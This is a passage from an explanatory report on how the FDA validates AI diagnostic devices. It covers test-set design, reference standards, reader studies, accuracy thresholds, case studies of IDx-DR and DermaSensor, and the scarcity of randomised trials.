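Arguably, the regulation should require evidence that a diagnostic tool improves health. Under it, the FDA must weigh "probable benefit to health" against probable harm, and a correct reading that changes nobody's treatment doesn't benefit anyone's health. The usual reply is that a diagnostic tool affects health only through what doctors do next, which the maker doesn't control, and that measuring the effect may take years. That reply is reasonable for a tool that finds a well-understood disease with an effective treatment.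 It is weaker for a tool that finds a new category of early or mild disease, because doctors may not yet know whether treating those patients helps.

### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's most complete account of how to validate an AI device is still a draft. The agency issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025) on 7 January 2025, marked "not for implementation at this time", and asked for comments by 7 April. It had planned to publish the draft by September 2024, according to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

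MedTech Dive reported that the FDA put the final version of the 2025 draft on its B-list for fiscal 2026. In the agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the A-list contains the priority documents and the B-list contains those that the device centre will publish if resources permit. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency moved finalisation up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027 on 1 October 2026, along with a draft guidance on generative AI. Fiscal 2027 ends in September 2027. The final version of the 2025 document does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

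The draft follows the order of a marketing submission, from the description of the device through data, model and validation to monitoring, cybersecurity and the public summary. The FDA divides validation into performance validation, which tests whether the device meets its specifications, including its accuracy, and human factors validation, which tests whether the intended users can operate it safely and interpret its output correctly. For devices without critical tasks, a simpler usability evaluation replaces human factors validation. A highly accurate tool could fail on usability if, for example, nurses took a risk score of 20 to mean a 20% chance of disease when it meant something else.

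AI developers use the word "validation" differently, as King & Spalding note. They often mean the stage at which they tune a model or choose between versions of it. A company that advertises "95% validation accuracy" may therefore be quoting a result on data that helped to shape the model, which would not count as clinical validation.

The FDA based the draft on its experience reviewing AI devices, so it is probably a fair picture of what reviewers ask for. King & Spalding recommend using it now to guide submissions. Parts of it also match binding requirements for particular devices. In the draft, the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate" for clinical validation, and the special controls for software like Viz HCM have required three since 2023.

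### Sealing the test data

Suppose a company builds software that marks possible nodules on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. This is a "medical image analyzer", a type of device that the FDA moved to Class II in January 2020. Before measuring the software's performance, the company should write down its study protocol and statistical plan and fix the version of the model. If it adjusted the threshold for marking a nodule after seeing the results, the test cases would in effect become training cases. For the same reason, the FDA wants to know about any difference between the version the company tested and the version it will sell.

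The test X-rays must be independent of the training X-rays. In the draft, the FDA recommends that companies keep the test X-rays away from the model's developers and generally take them from hospitals that supplied no development data. Testing on a random tenth of the original collection is a weaker safeguard, because those images share the collection's quirks. If every patient with a nodule had their X-ray on the same machine, the network could score well on both the training and test images by recognising the machine. The FDA gives the example of a model trained on photographs of melanomas that include a ruler, which may learn to detect rulers.

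Data from a single hospital are generally not enough. The FDA suggests combining data from different settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital, and describing the scanners, imaging protocols and patients at each. The FDA accepts data from abroad if the company explains how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. Because AI models can be unusually sensitive to local patterns, the agency may want a higher share of American data for them than for other devices.

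Few people in a random sample have a lung nodule, so companies usually enrich the test set with patients who do. The FDA accepts this, as well as what it calls a stress test, a set with extra cases that clinicians find difficult. It advises against choosing cases based on how the tool performs on them.

Good test sets are expensive, so companies are tempted to reuse them for the next version of the software. Each time, the developers learn something about which cases the tool gets wrong, and the next version may improve on those cases without improving in general. The FDA discourages reusing a test set after retraining. If a company wants to do so anyway, the FDA recommends drawing the cases at random from a larger, growing database, limiting how often each case appears, logging every access, and reporting only summary results to anyone outside the team that runs the test. The company should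 also compare accuracy on the old and new cases, since a gap would suggest that the model has adapted to the old ones.

Leaving cases out can distort the result too. Many tools first check the quality of an image and refuse to analyse poor ones. The FDA describes two skin apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more images than the other. The stricter app can look more accurate simply because it rejects difficult cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that each app examines 200 people who have the disease:

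| | Strict app | Lenient app |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 40 | 10 |
| Disease found | 152 of 160 analysed | 171 of 190 analysed |
| Sensitivity among analysed images | 95% | 90% |
| Sensitivity if every rejected case counts as missed | 76% | 85.5% |

The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images and running this worst-case calculation. A clinician can usually retake a bad photograph, so the true figure is often somewhere between the two. But a buyer who saw only the third row would choose the wrong app.

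### Setting the reference standard

The company next needs to know which X-rays really show a nodule. It can use a biopsy, a later scan, the patient's medical follow-up or the judgement of experts. Biopsies are the most reliable, but doctors perform them only on people they already suspect have the disease. If the company included only patients with a biopsy, it would leave out most healthy people and most of the nodules that everyone overlooked. The FDA calls this verification bias.

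A panel of radiologists can judge every image, but its members will disagree. In the draft, the FDA asks how many experts took part, what qualifications they had, what information they saw, how the company settled disagreements and how much their answers varied. The experts must not see the tool's output, since a mark on the screen could sway them. They should also not later serve as readers in the reader study.

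The standard the company chooses affects what the accuracy figure means. If the panel judges the same X-rays that the tool reads, a nodule too faint for any radiologist to see counts as absent, and a tool that detects it is marked as giving a false alarm. A panel that also sees a later CT scan can count that detection as correct. It will also record more misses, because the CT scan shows nodules that nobody could have found on the X-ray alone.

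### The standalone study

In the standalone study, the software reads the sealed images by itself and the company compares its answers with the reference standard. The main results are sensitivity and specificity. Most networks produce a score, and the maker sets a threshold that turns it into a yes or no. With a lower threshold, the tool finds more nodules but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for a tool that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

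AUC is useful for comparing tools because it doesn't depend on where each maker set the threshold. But a hospital has to use one threshold, and AUC doesn't show how many patients the tool would miss at that threshold.

The FDA generally requires a 95% confidence interval for the main result, and the lower end of that interval has to clear the performance goal. If some patients contributed several images, the calculation must allow for that, because 300 X-rays from 100 people carry less information than 300 from 300 different people. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. The company should also report results by sex, age, race, hospital and scanner, but a group has to be large enough for a statistical test only if the company makes a specific claim about it.

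### The reader study

The nodule software's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it will help radiologists, who may ignore its correct marks or follow its wrong ones. The special controls for medical image analyzers therefore include a binding requirement that the maker show the device improves its readers' accuracy. This requirement does not apply to triage software such as ContaCT, which has its own special controls. *Clinical Performance Assessment* gives the FDA's nonbinding advice on how to design the study.

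The usual study design has many readers and many cases. It is called fully crossed when every reader reads every case both with and without the tool. With 15 radiologists and 300 X-rays, that makes 9,000 readings. Because the same radiologists read the same images with and without the tool, a difference in results cannot come from one group having better doctors or easier images. The FDA notes that a fully crossed design gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases.

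Radiologists may remember an X-ray that they have seen before, so the FDA recommends at least four weeks between the two sessions. Half of the cases start with the tool and half without it:

| | First session | Second session, at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays 1–150 | Without the tool | With the tool |
| X-rays 151–300 | With the tool | Without the tool |

Differences in radiologists' fatigue or practice between sessions affect both conditions equally and cancel out. The design suits tools that show their marks from the start.

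For a tool that gives a second opinion, the company can use a sequential design, in which the radiologist records a judgement, then immediately sees the tool's marks and may revise it. This design is quicker, and radiologists vary less between the two judgements. But some of the improvement may come from the extra time spent on a second look, and radiologists who know that help is coming may be less careful at first. To address this, the FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases, separately for each radiologist, to be judged only without the tool, and revealing which ones only after the first judgement. Other radiologists still see the tool's marks on those cases.

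For each radiologist, the company calculates the AUC with and without the tool, then averages the differences across radiologists. The confidence interval has to reflect that other X-rays or other radiologists could have given a different result. Adding X-rays reduces only part of this uncertainty, so a study with 10,000 X-rays and three radiologists from the same clinic would reveal little about how much the tool helps radiologists elsewhere.

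Readers should also decide whether to call the patient back, as they would at work. The FDA wants sensitivity and specificity to come from this decision, because a rating on a 100-point scale doesn't show what the radiologist would have done.

These decisions can show a drawback that the AUC does not. Innolitics summarises an FDA file on an image-reading tool whose maker ran a fully crossed study. With the tool, the readers' AUC rose by 0.048 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.066) and their sensitivity by an average of 13.6 percentage points, but their specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1%. If 100 of every 1,000 images showed disease, these readers would find about 14 more of them with the tool and wrongly flag about 64 more normal images. If only 10 of every 1,000 did, they would find one or two more and wrongly flag about 70 more. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms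 depends on what happens to the people who get a false alarm, which the study did not measure.

### The laboratory and the clinic

The calculation for 10 in 1,000 also assumes that radiologists behave the same way when disease is rare, and they may not. In an enriched test set, they soon notice that many images are abnormal and may start to look harder or flag more. They also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. The FDA acknowledges both problems and adds that a test set full of difficult cases can exaggerate the benefit of a tool that helps most with those cases.

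Radiologists work under the same artificial conditions with and without the tool, so some of these distortions cancel out, but those that affect radiologists' trust in the tool do not. If half of the test images show a nodule, most of the tool's marks will be right, and radiologists have good reason to follow them. In a screening programme, most marks will be wrong, and after a few weeks radiologists may stop paying attention to them. The tool could then help less in the clinic than in the study.

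The alternative is a field test, in which radiologists use the tool on real patients as they arrive. The FDA counts randomised trials as field tests and describes a study of stored, enriched cases as a "possible surrogate" for one. Field tests are hard to run because they need so many patients. If 5 in 1,000 people screened have cancer, a study that needs 200 cancers has to enrol 40,000 people. Full crossing is also hard with live patients, since a hospital can't easily have 15 radiologists read the same scan before treating someone. The FDA accepts other designs when full crossing is impractical.

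### Tools that act alone

Some tools give a result without a clinician reading the image. In the draft, the FDA describes a continuum from these autonomous systems to aids that leave the interpretation to a person. Reader studies are usually the main evidence for aids in medical imaging. An autonomous tool has no reader to study, so the main evidence has to be its standalone accuracy. For the FDA, the choice of study depends on the intended use, but there are good reasons why an autonomous tool needs a prospective study, which enrols patients as they come in, at the sites where people will use the tool.

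Autonomous tools lack the safeguard that ContaCT had, a radiologist who still read every scan. When one misses a disease, the patient goes home with a normal result, and nobody else looks at the image.

Stored images also come from the wrong setting. Trained technicians took most of them, and someone had already judged them good enough to keep. An autonomous tool is most useful where there are no specialists, such as a family doctor's office, where the person using the camera may have had a few hours of training. A study of stored images cannot count the patients for whom that person cannot get a usable picture. Hospital archives also tend to contain more advanced disease than a family doctor sees, and advanced disease is easier to detect. This is why the maker of the first autonomous tool for diabetic eye disease tested it in primary care clinics.

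A prospective study of this kind is still clinical validation. The investigators run the tool on each patient and compare its result with that patient's reference standard result. To learn whether the tool improved anyone's health, they would also need to compare patients who had access to it with patients who did not.

The FDA also points out that users may be less likely to notice a decline in accuracy when a device is part of a highly automated process. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants changes to the details.

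A tool may act more independently in practice than the intended use on its label implies. A radiologist with a long worklist may accept an aid's output without really checking it, in which case the aid has acted alone for that patient. Volunteers in a reader study have less reason to do this because they know they are being scored.

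## Accuracy thresholds and who sets them

The FDA does not require every diagnostic tool to reach the same accuracy. It has authorised eye software that misses about one diseased patient in eight, and a skin device that flags four out of five harmless lesions. The evidence it requires depends on the device, so a tool's threshold may be a performance goal, or it may follow from the predicate or the special controls.

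### Where the figure comes from

A performance goal is an accuracy figure that the maker fixes before its study, usually after discussing it with the FDA. The FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) also describes the objective performance criterion, which is based on historical data from clinical studies or patient registries, according to a note from the American Statistical Association. The FDA regards a performance goal as weaker evidence than a criterion, according to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy. Performance goals suit technology without a long record, including most diagnostic AI.

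A 510(k) applicant can take its threshold from the predicate instead. In June 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 of the eye software IDx-DR. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists the acceptance criterion as substantial equivalence to version 2.0, without a number. Using stored data from the original trial, its maker reported a sensitivity of 87.7% for the new version against 87.4% for the old one, and a specificity of 90.1% against 89.5%.

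Special controls tend to specify what the manufacturer must measure, but not the score the device must reach. The controls for retinal diagnostic software require sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive values, and confidence intervals, but set no minimum for any of them. The controls for medical image analyzers come closer to setting a threshold. They require readers to perform better with the device than without it, but don't specify by how much.

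### How a study beats its goal

A goal is harder to beat with the lower end of the confidence interval than with the observed figure. Suppose the goal is a sensitivity of 80%. If a tool finds 87 of 100 patients with the disease, its observed sensitivity is 87%, but the interval runs from 79.0% to 92.2%, so the study fails. If it finds 174 of 200, its observed sensitivity is also 87%, but the interval runs from 81.6% to 91.0%, so the study passes.

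These are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. With this method, the lower bound beats the goal when the observed share is greater than

goal + 1.96 × √(goal × (1 − goal) ÷ n)

where n is the number of patients with the disease. For a goal of 80%, the formula gives these requirements:

| Patients with the disease | Number the tool must find | Observed sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
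| 100 | 88 | 88% |
| 200 | 172 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 825 | 82.5% |

The rule guards against a lucky result in a small study, but it can also fail good tools. A tool with a true sensitivity of 87% would fail more than half the time with 100 cases and about 30% of the time with 200. A maker can improve its odds by enrolling more patients or, at no expense, by agreeing on a lower goal with the FDA.

### IDx-DR, a diagnosis without a clinician

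Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if not treated in time. IDx-DR analyses two photographs of each eye, taken in a family doctor's office, and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, without a clinician reading the photographs. The FDA granted its De Novo request on 11 April 2018, making IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

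*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. IDx, the maker, funded it, but an outside company locked the software and held the results so that IDx could not access them. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy between January and July 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. During the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan showing the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers at a specialist centre graded the professional images without seeing the software's answers, and their majority grade was the reference standard.

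Partway through the study, the investigators began seeking people with poorly controlled blood sugar to enrol enough patients with the disease. In total, 819 participants had both a software result and a reference grade. The software detected more than mild retinopathy in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. It detected every case from the middle of the severity scale upwards, but missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

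Under the trial's statistical plan, the investigators tested whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The abstract instead gives pre-specified figures of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls performance thresholds. The observed results exceeded this higher pair, which was the accuracy the investigators assumed when they calculated how many patients to enrol. They also linked it to regulatory requirements, so the FDA may have wanted the observed figures to reach it.

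The difference matters because the lower bound for sensitivity was about 82%, which is above 75% but below 85%. By the formula above, a goal of 85% would have required the software to find 179 of the 198 patients, while a goal of 75% required only 161. Someone who reads that IDx-DR "exceeded 85%" could conclude that the trial ruled out any sensitivity below 85%, when it ruled out only those below about 82%.

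The lower goal also allowed for missing data. Forty participants had no usable reference grade, and when the investigators assumed that the software was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7% with a lower bound of 76.7%. The software could not read the photographs of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower sensitivity to 83%, but that is too harsh, because the labelling tells doctors to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

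The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed, and because patients should still see an eye specialist every year. The annual visit is a weak safeguard, though, because many patients skip it, which is the main argument for IDx-DR. A patient who has just received a reassuring result may be even less inclined to go.

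### A higher goal with fewer patients

Other makers of retinal software have agreed to different goals. AEYE Health's AEYE-DS, which is the same device type as IDx-DR, received 510(k) clearance in November 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists the device's goals as 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, several points above the figures that IDx-DR had to beat. The company's paper, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), reports a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 91.4%, with lower bounds of 83.3% and 88.2%, both above the goals.

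The AEYE-DS study looks like a stricter test than IDx-DR's, but far fewer of its patients had the disease. The published percentages and intervals correspond to the software finding 53 of the 57 patients with the disease. If it had missed one more, the lower bound on sensitivity would have dropped to about 81% and the study would have fallen short of its goal. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%, so the study does not prove that AEYE-DS finds a larger share of cases than IDx-DR.

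The maker of IDx-DR repeated this process for a version that works with a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company designed the 2023 trial with the FDA's input on the endpoints and statistical tests.

### DermaSensor, an aid to referral

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a patch of skin and analyses what scatters back. It is meant to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over with a lesion the doctor already suspects is cancer. It displays either "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10, or "Monitor". The FDA granted its De Novo request in January 2024.

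In the main study, 30 primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients. Doctors took a biopsy of every lesion, whatever they or the device thought of it, so the reference standard did not depend on either. The laboratory found 224 high-risk lesions, meaning a skin cancer or a highly abnormal mole. The FDA's decision summary, in Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, compares the device with the doctors' own judgement:

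| | Device alone | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 95.5% (91.7% to 97.6%) | 83.0% (77.7% to 87.3%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 20.7% (18.5% to 23.1%) | 54.2% (50.7% to 57.6%) |

The company had set itself three targets. The device had to be more sensitive than the doctors, and its sensitivity had to exceed 90%, roughly what the literature reports for dermatologists. Its sensitivity and specificity also had to add up to more than 100%. Meeting that last target only shows that the device does better than chance, since one that flagged 95.5% of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 4.5%, which add up to exactly 100%. DermaSensor met all three targets, but the company set no separate target for specificity.

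The FDA called the specificity clinically acceptable when paired with such high sensitivity, because missing a cancer, particularly a melanoma, is much worse than an unnecessary referral. It also noted that the device is only one part of the doctor's decision. The device compares better with the doctors than the table suggests, since anyone can raise their sensitivity by referring more people. The FDA calculated that doctors who referred enough patients to match the device's sensitivity would have had a specificity of only 9.0%. The device therefore adds information, and its higher AUC (0.79, against 0.74 for the doctors) supports this.

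The argument from melanoma is harder to make, because melanoma is the cancer the device detects least well. It flagged about 98% of the two more common and usually less dangerous skin cancers, but only 24 of 29 melanomas (83%, with a lower confidence bound of 64%). *Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Skin Lesions* (Merry, Croghan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the device missed eight cancers in patients aged 40 or over, four of them melanomas. Doctors also find melanoma hard to detect. When 77 doctors judged images of mostly pigmented lesions, they referred 69% of the melanomas without the device and 75% with it.

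The "Monitor" result is also unstable. In a repeatability study, a second scan of the same lesion agreed with a negative result less than half the time. The FDA judged this acceptable given the clinical results and noted that the labelling includes it.

### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a tool is right about people whose condition is already known. A doctor reading a result needs to know how likely that result is to be right. Predictive values give that likelihood. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't. Both change with prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease.

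The table applies the two tools' observed accuracy to 1,000 patients, assuming one suspicious lesion each for DermaSensor:

| | IDx-DR, 10% have the disease | IDx-DR, 5% | DermaSensor, 10% | DermaSensor, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 87 | 44 | 96 | 48 |
| Cases missed | 13 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms | 94 | 99 | 713 | 753 |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

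When prevalence halves, the tools miss half as many cases but raise slightly more false alarms, because there are more healthy people to flag. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, therefore falls steeply. It was 73% in the IDx-DR trial, where 24% of participants had the disease, so a clinic with a smaller share of diseased patients should expect a lower figure.

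Both tools have high negative predictive values, but in large part because prevalence is low. At 5% prevalence, a doctor who told every patient they were healthy would be right 95% of the time.

A false alarm from IDx-DR sends the patient to an eye examination that guidelines already recommend every year, while one from DermaSensor can lead to a dermatology appointment and a biopsy. DermaSensor flags about 800 of the 1,000 patients at either prevalence, but the doctor would have referred many of them without it, having already suspected the lesion.

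The reader study gives a better idea of what the device adds. In *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (2025), 108 primary care doctors referred 82.0% of cancers without the device and 91.4% with it, while their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, that means about nine more cancers referred and 106 more false alarms, or about 11 false alarms for each additional cancer. At 5% prevalence, the ratio rises to about 24 to 1. Many people would accept 24 unnecessary appointments to find a melanoma. The trade-off is less attractive for a slow-growing carcinoma that a doctor would probably catch at the next visit.

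A tool's accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device*, tested DermaSensor on 150 lesions that patients had noticed and brought to dermatology clinics. The device flagged 138 of them, including all 22 cancers, and its specificity was 9.4%, less than half the figure in the main study. When the investigators counted only scores of 7 or more as positive, specificity rose to 67.2%, but the device missed three cancers.

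Very low specificity can also help drive a product off the market. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, describe MelaFind, an earlier melanoma device for dermatologists with a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 9.9%. Its maker discontinued it, partly because it led to unnecessary biopsies. Venkatesh and colleagues urge the FDA to monitor whether DermaSensor sets off similar chains of unneeded care.

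### Which comparator is the right one

IDx-DR had to exceed fixed accuracy thresholds, while DermaSensor had to outperform primary care doctors and exceed a threshold that represented dermatologists' performance. Regulators, manufacturers and clinicians disagree about which of these comparisons to use, and the choice can determine whether a tool passes.

The best argument for a fixed accuracy threshold is that hospitals could compare products held to the same standard, and a maker could not pass by choosing weak doctors as the comparison group in its study. A fixed threshold would also prevent the drift in accuracy that can occur when each new device is compared with an earlier one, called its predicate. This drift became possible for melanoma detectors when the FDA moved them to Class II. The FDA already publishes performance criteria for certain well-understood devices. Under its *Safety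 and Performance Based Pathway* (2019), makers of these devices can show equivalence by meeting the criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate.

An accuracy threshold means little unless the test is also fixed. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the gap to the trial's broader reference images, less experienced photographers and less selective enrolment. The software would have met a common goal of 90% in the laboratory and missed it in the clinic. To set a common goal, the FDA would also have to standardise the patients and the reference standard for each disease.

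Comparing a tool with the average clinician makes sense because that is whom most patients see. Using a tool that does better than the typical family doctor on the same lesions should help the typical patient, even if a leading specialist would do better still. The same idea has come up in the debate on generative AI devices as the "median clinician". But the comparison has to cover false alarms as well as missed cases. DermaSensor's main target compared only sensitivity, and the doctors had much higher specificity. The average can also be a low standard for tasks that most clinicians do badly.

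The case for holding a tool to the standard of the best clinician is strongest when no one follows up on the tool's answer. A patient whom IDx-DR clears may not see anyone else that year, and a specialist would have looked for more than retinopathy. Eleven participants in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them because it was not built to find that disease. The reference standard already compares the tool with experts, since it relies on expert readers who have better images than any family doctor has. But if regulators required a tool to match the experts, they could keep useful products away from people who have no expert to consult. Venkatesh and colleagues put the average wait for a dermatology appointment at 35 days.

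The comparison that matters most to the patient is with the **care they would otherwise get**. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that Malvina Eydelman, who led the FDA division responsible for eye devices, said about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. Even those who go may not get an accurate answer. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale.

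Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, half of all patients see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologists find 73% of the cases they see. They would detect about 37 of the 100 cases, while IDx-DR would detect 87 if every patient took the test. The advantage shrinks if patients who would have seen a specialist take the test instead, and disappears for those whose specialist is better than the software. Usual care can also be so poor that almost any tool beats it, so the weakest products would most easily enter the clinics that most need good ones.

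A tool that improves on usual care overall can still make it worse for some patients. In the DermaSensor study of mostly pigmented lesions, the device's output led doctors to change 248 decisions on cancers from "do not refer" to "refer", and 49 from "refer" to "do not refer". The FDA reasonably interpreted this five-to-one ratio as an overall benefit, but the doctor's unaided judgement would have been better for the patients behind the 49 decisions.

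The comparator should therefore depend on what the tool's result replaces. A "Monitor" result that stops a referral replaces a dermatologist's opinion, so the 90% target was the relevant one for DermaSensor. The device exceeded that target for skin cancers overall but was not shown to exceed it for melanoma. Retinal screening of patients whose eyes would otherwise go unexamined replaces nothing, so a sensitivity of 87% is a large gain there.

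## Randomised trials

Retinal software that finds 87% of cases helps patients only if clinics offer the test and the people it flags then get treatment. Accuracy studies do not measure whether this happens, but a randomised controlled trial can. Investigators randomly assign patients, doctors or clinics to either the tool or usual care, then compare the patients' outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the tool.

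No FDA rule requires a randomised trial for an AI diagnostic tool. The regulation on valid scientific evidence allows weaker study designs, and Congress has limited what the agency may request. When a 510(k) applicant's device differs technologically from its predicate, the FDA may ask only for information "necessary to making substantial equivalence determinations". The agency quotes this provision in its 2013 guidance on pivotal studies.

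In the same guidance, which the FDA still lists as final, the agency says that accuracy may not be enough when diagnosis and treatment happen together, as in some endoscopy, or when it is unclear that an accurate diagnosis benefits patients. In these cases it may want an outcome study, in which doctors act on the tool's result and investigators follow the patients. Sometimes the study needs a control group whose doctors do not use the result. The FDA generally prefers randomised designs for outcome studies and expects a maker who chooses a weaker design to explain why the possible biases can be ignored.

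GI Genius draws green squares around possible growths on live colonoscopy video, and the doctor can remove a growth during the same procedure. Tests on stored video could show whether the software recognises growths, but not whether doctors steering the camera find more of them with its help. According to the FDA's *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*, the agency relied on a randomised trial of 700 people in Italy. AJMC's *FDA clears first AI device to find possible cancerous hot spots* reports that the main analysis covered 263 of them, 136 examined with the software and 127 without. Doctors found at least one laboratory-confirmed cancer or precancerous growth in 55.1% of patients with the software and 42.0% without it, according to Innolitics.

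The maker of CADDIE, a later colonoscopy tool, also ran a randomised trial. Innolitics reports that among 841 patients, doctors found an average of 0.82 precancerous growths per colonoscopy with the tool and 0.62 without it. Both results concern what doctors found during the examination. Learning whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer would take years.

### What an accuracy study leaves out

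A trial of an AI stethoscope in British general practice shows how an accurate tool can fail to change care. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a device that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple ECG. Three algorithms, all with regulatory approval, report whether the patient may have a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, or valve disease. The investigators randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to continue as usual. Together the practices had more than 1.5 million registered patients.

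After 12 months, the practices with the device had not diagnosed more heart failure than the other practices. Their diagnosis rate was 0.94 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so an increase of more than 2% is unlikely. The main reason was that many doctors did not use the device consistently, according to Medcalf in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. The device added steps to the appointment and did not connect well with patient records. In total, 972 clinicians used it for 12,725 examinations, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients.

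Patients whom doctors examined with the device were nearly twice as likely to receive a new heart failure diagnosis as those not examined with it. The device may explain part of this difference, but doctors chose whom to examine, and they presumably used it when they already suspected a heart problem. The device also has to improve on a doctor's own judgement with an ordinary stethoscope, as the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out.

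Trials can also show which way of using a tool works. The review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial in which software that reads ECGs raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In another trial, software searched medical records for signs of dementia. The software alone did not increase diagnoses (10.3% of patients, against 12.4% with usual care), but diagnoses rose to 15.4% of patients when clinics combined it with a patient questionnaire. An accuracy study of the software would have given the same result with or without the questionnaire.

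### Two counts of the evidence

Two research groups have searched public records to find how many authorised tools have been tested in randomised trials, and their headline figures differ widely.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's published documents on 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that the maker had not conducted one for 218, and did not specify for 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, 193 used existing data, and the documents did not give the design of the other 259.

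Lunde and colleagues took ClinicalTrials.gov numbers from the FDA's summaries of 1,357 devices, checked each registration, and searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for publications. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials, of which 12 had posted results. In three trials the main outcome was patient-centred, meaning that it measured something patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness, a hospital stay or quality of life.

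| | Windecker and colleagues | Lunde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 903, listed up to 31 August 2024 | 1,357, listed up to 5 December 2025 |
| Sources | FDA web pages and summaries | FDA list and summaries, a radiology catalogue, ClinicalTrials.gov, PubMed |
| What counted | Any clinical performance study in the FDA's documents | A registered trial linked to the device |
| Devices that qualified | 505 (55.9%) | 34 (2.5%) |
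| Narrowest group | 12 with a randomised study | 3 with a patient-centred main outcome |

Most of the gap between 505 and 34 arises because the two groups counted different things. A maker who runs software on 300 stored scans has done a clinical performance study, but seldom registers it as a trial. The 12 and the 34 also count different things. Registered studies need not be randomised, and most of the 34 were observational. Four were retrospective. The 34 would also exclude any randomised trial whose registration number was missing from the FDA's summary.

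The figure of 12 is a minimum because many documents do not describe the study design. If the undescribed studies were randomised as often as the described ones, the total would be about 25, still under 3% of the 903 devices. Lunde and colleagues reached the figure of three by classifying trials strictly by their main outcome, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary result would not count. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure.

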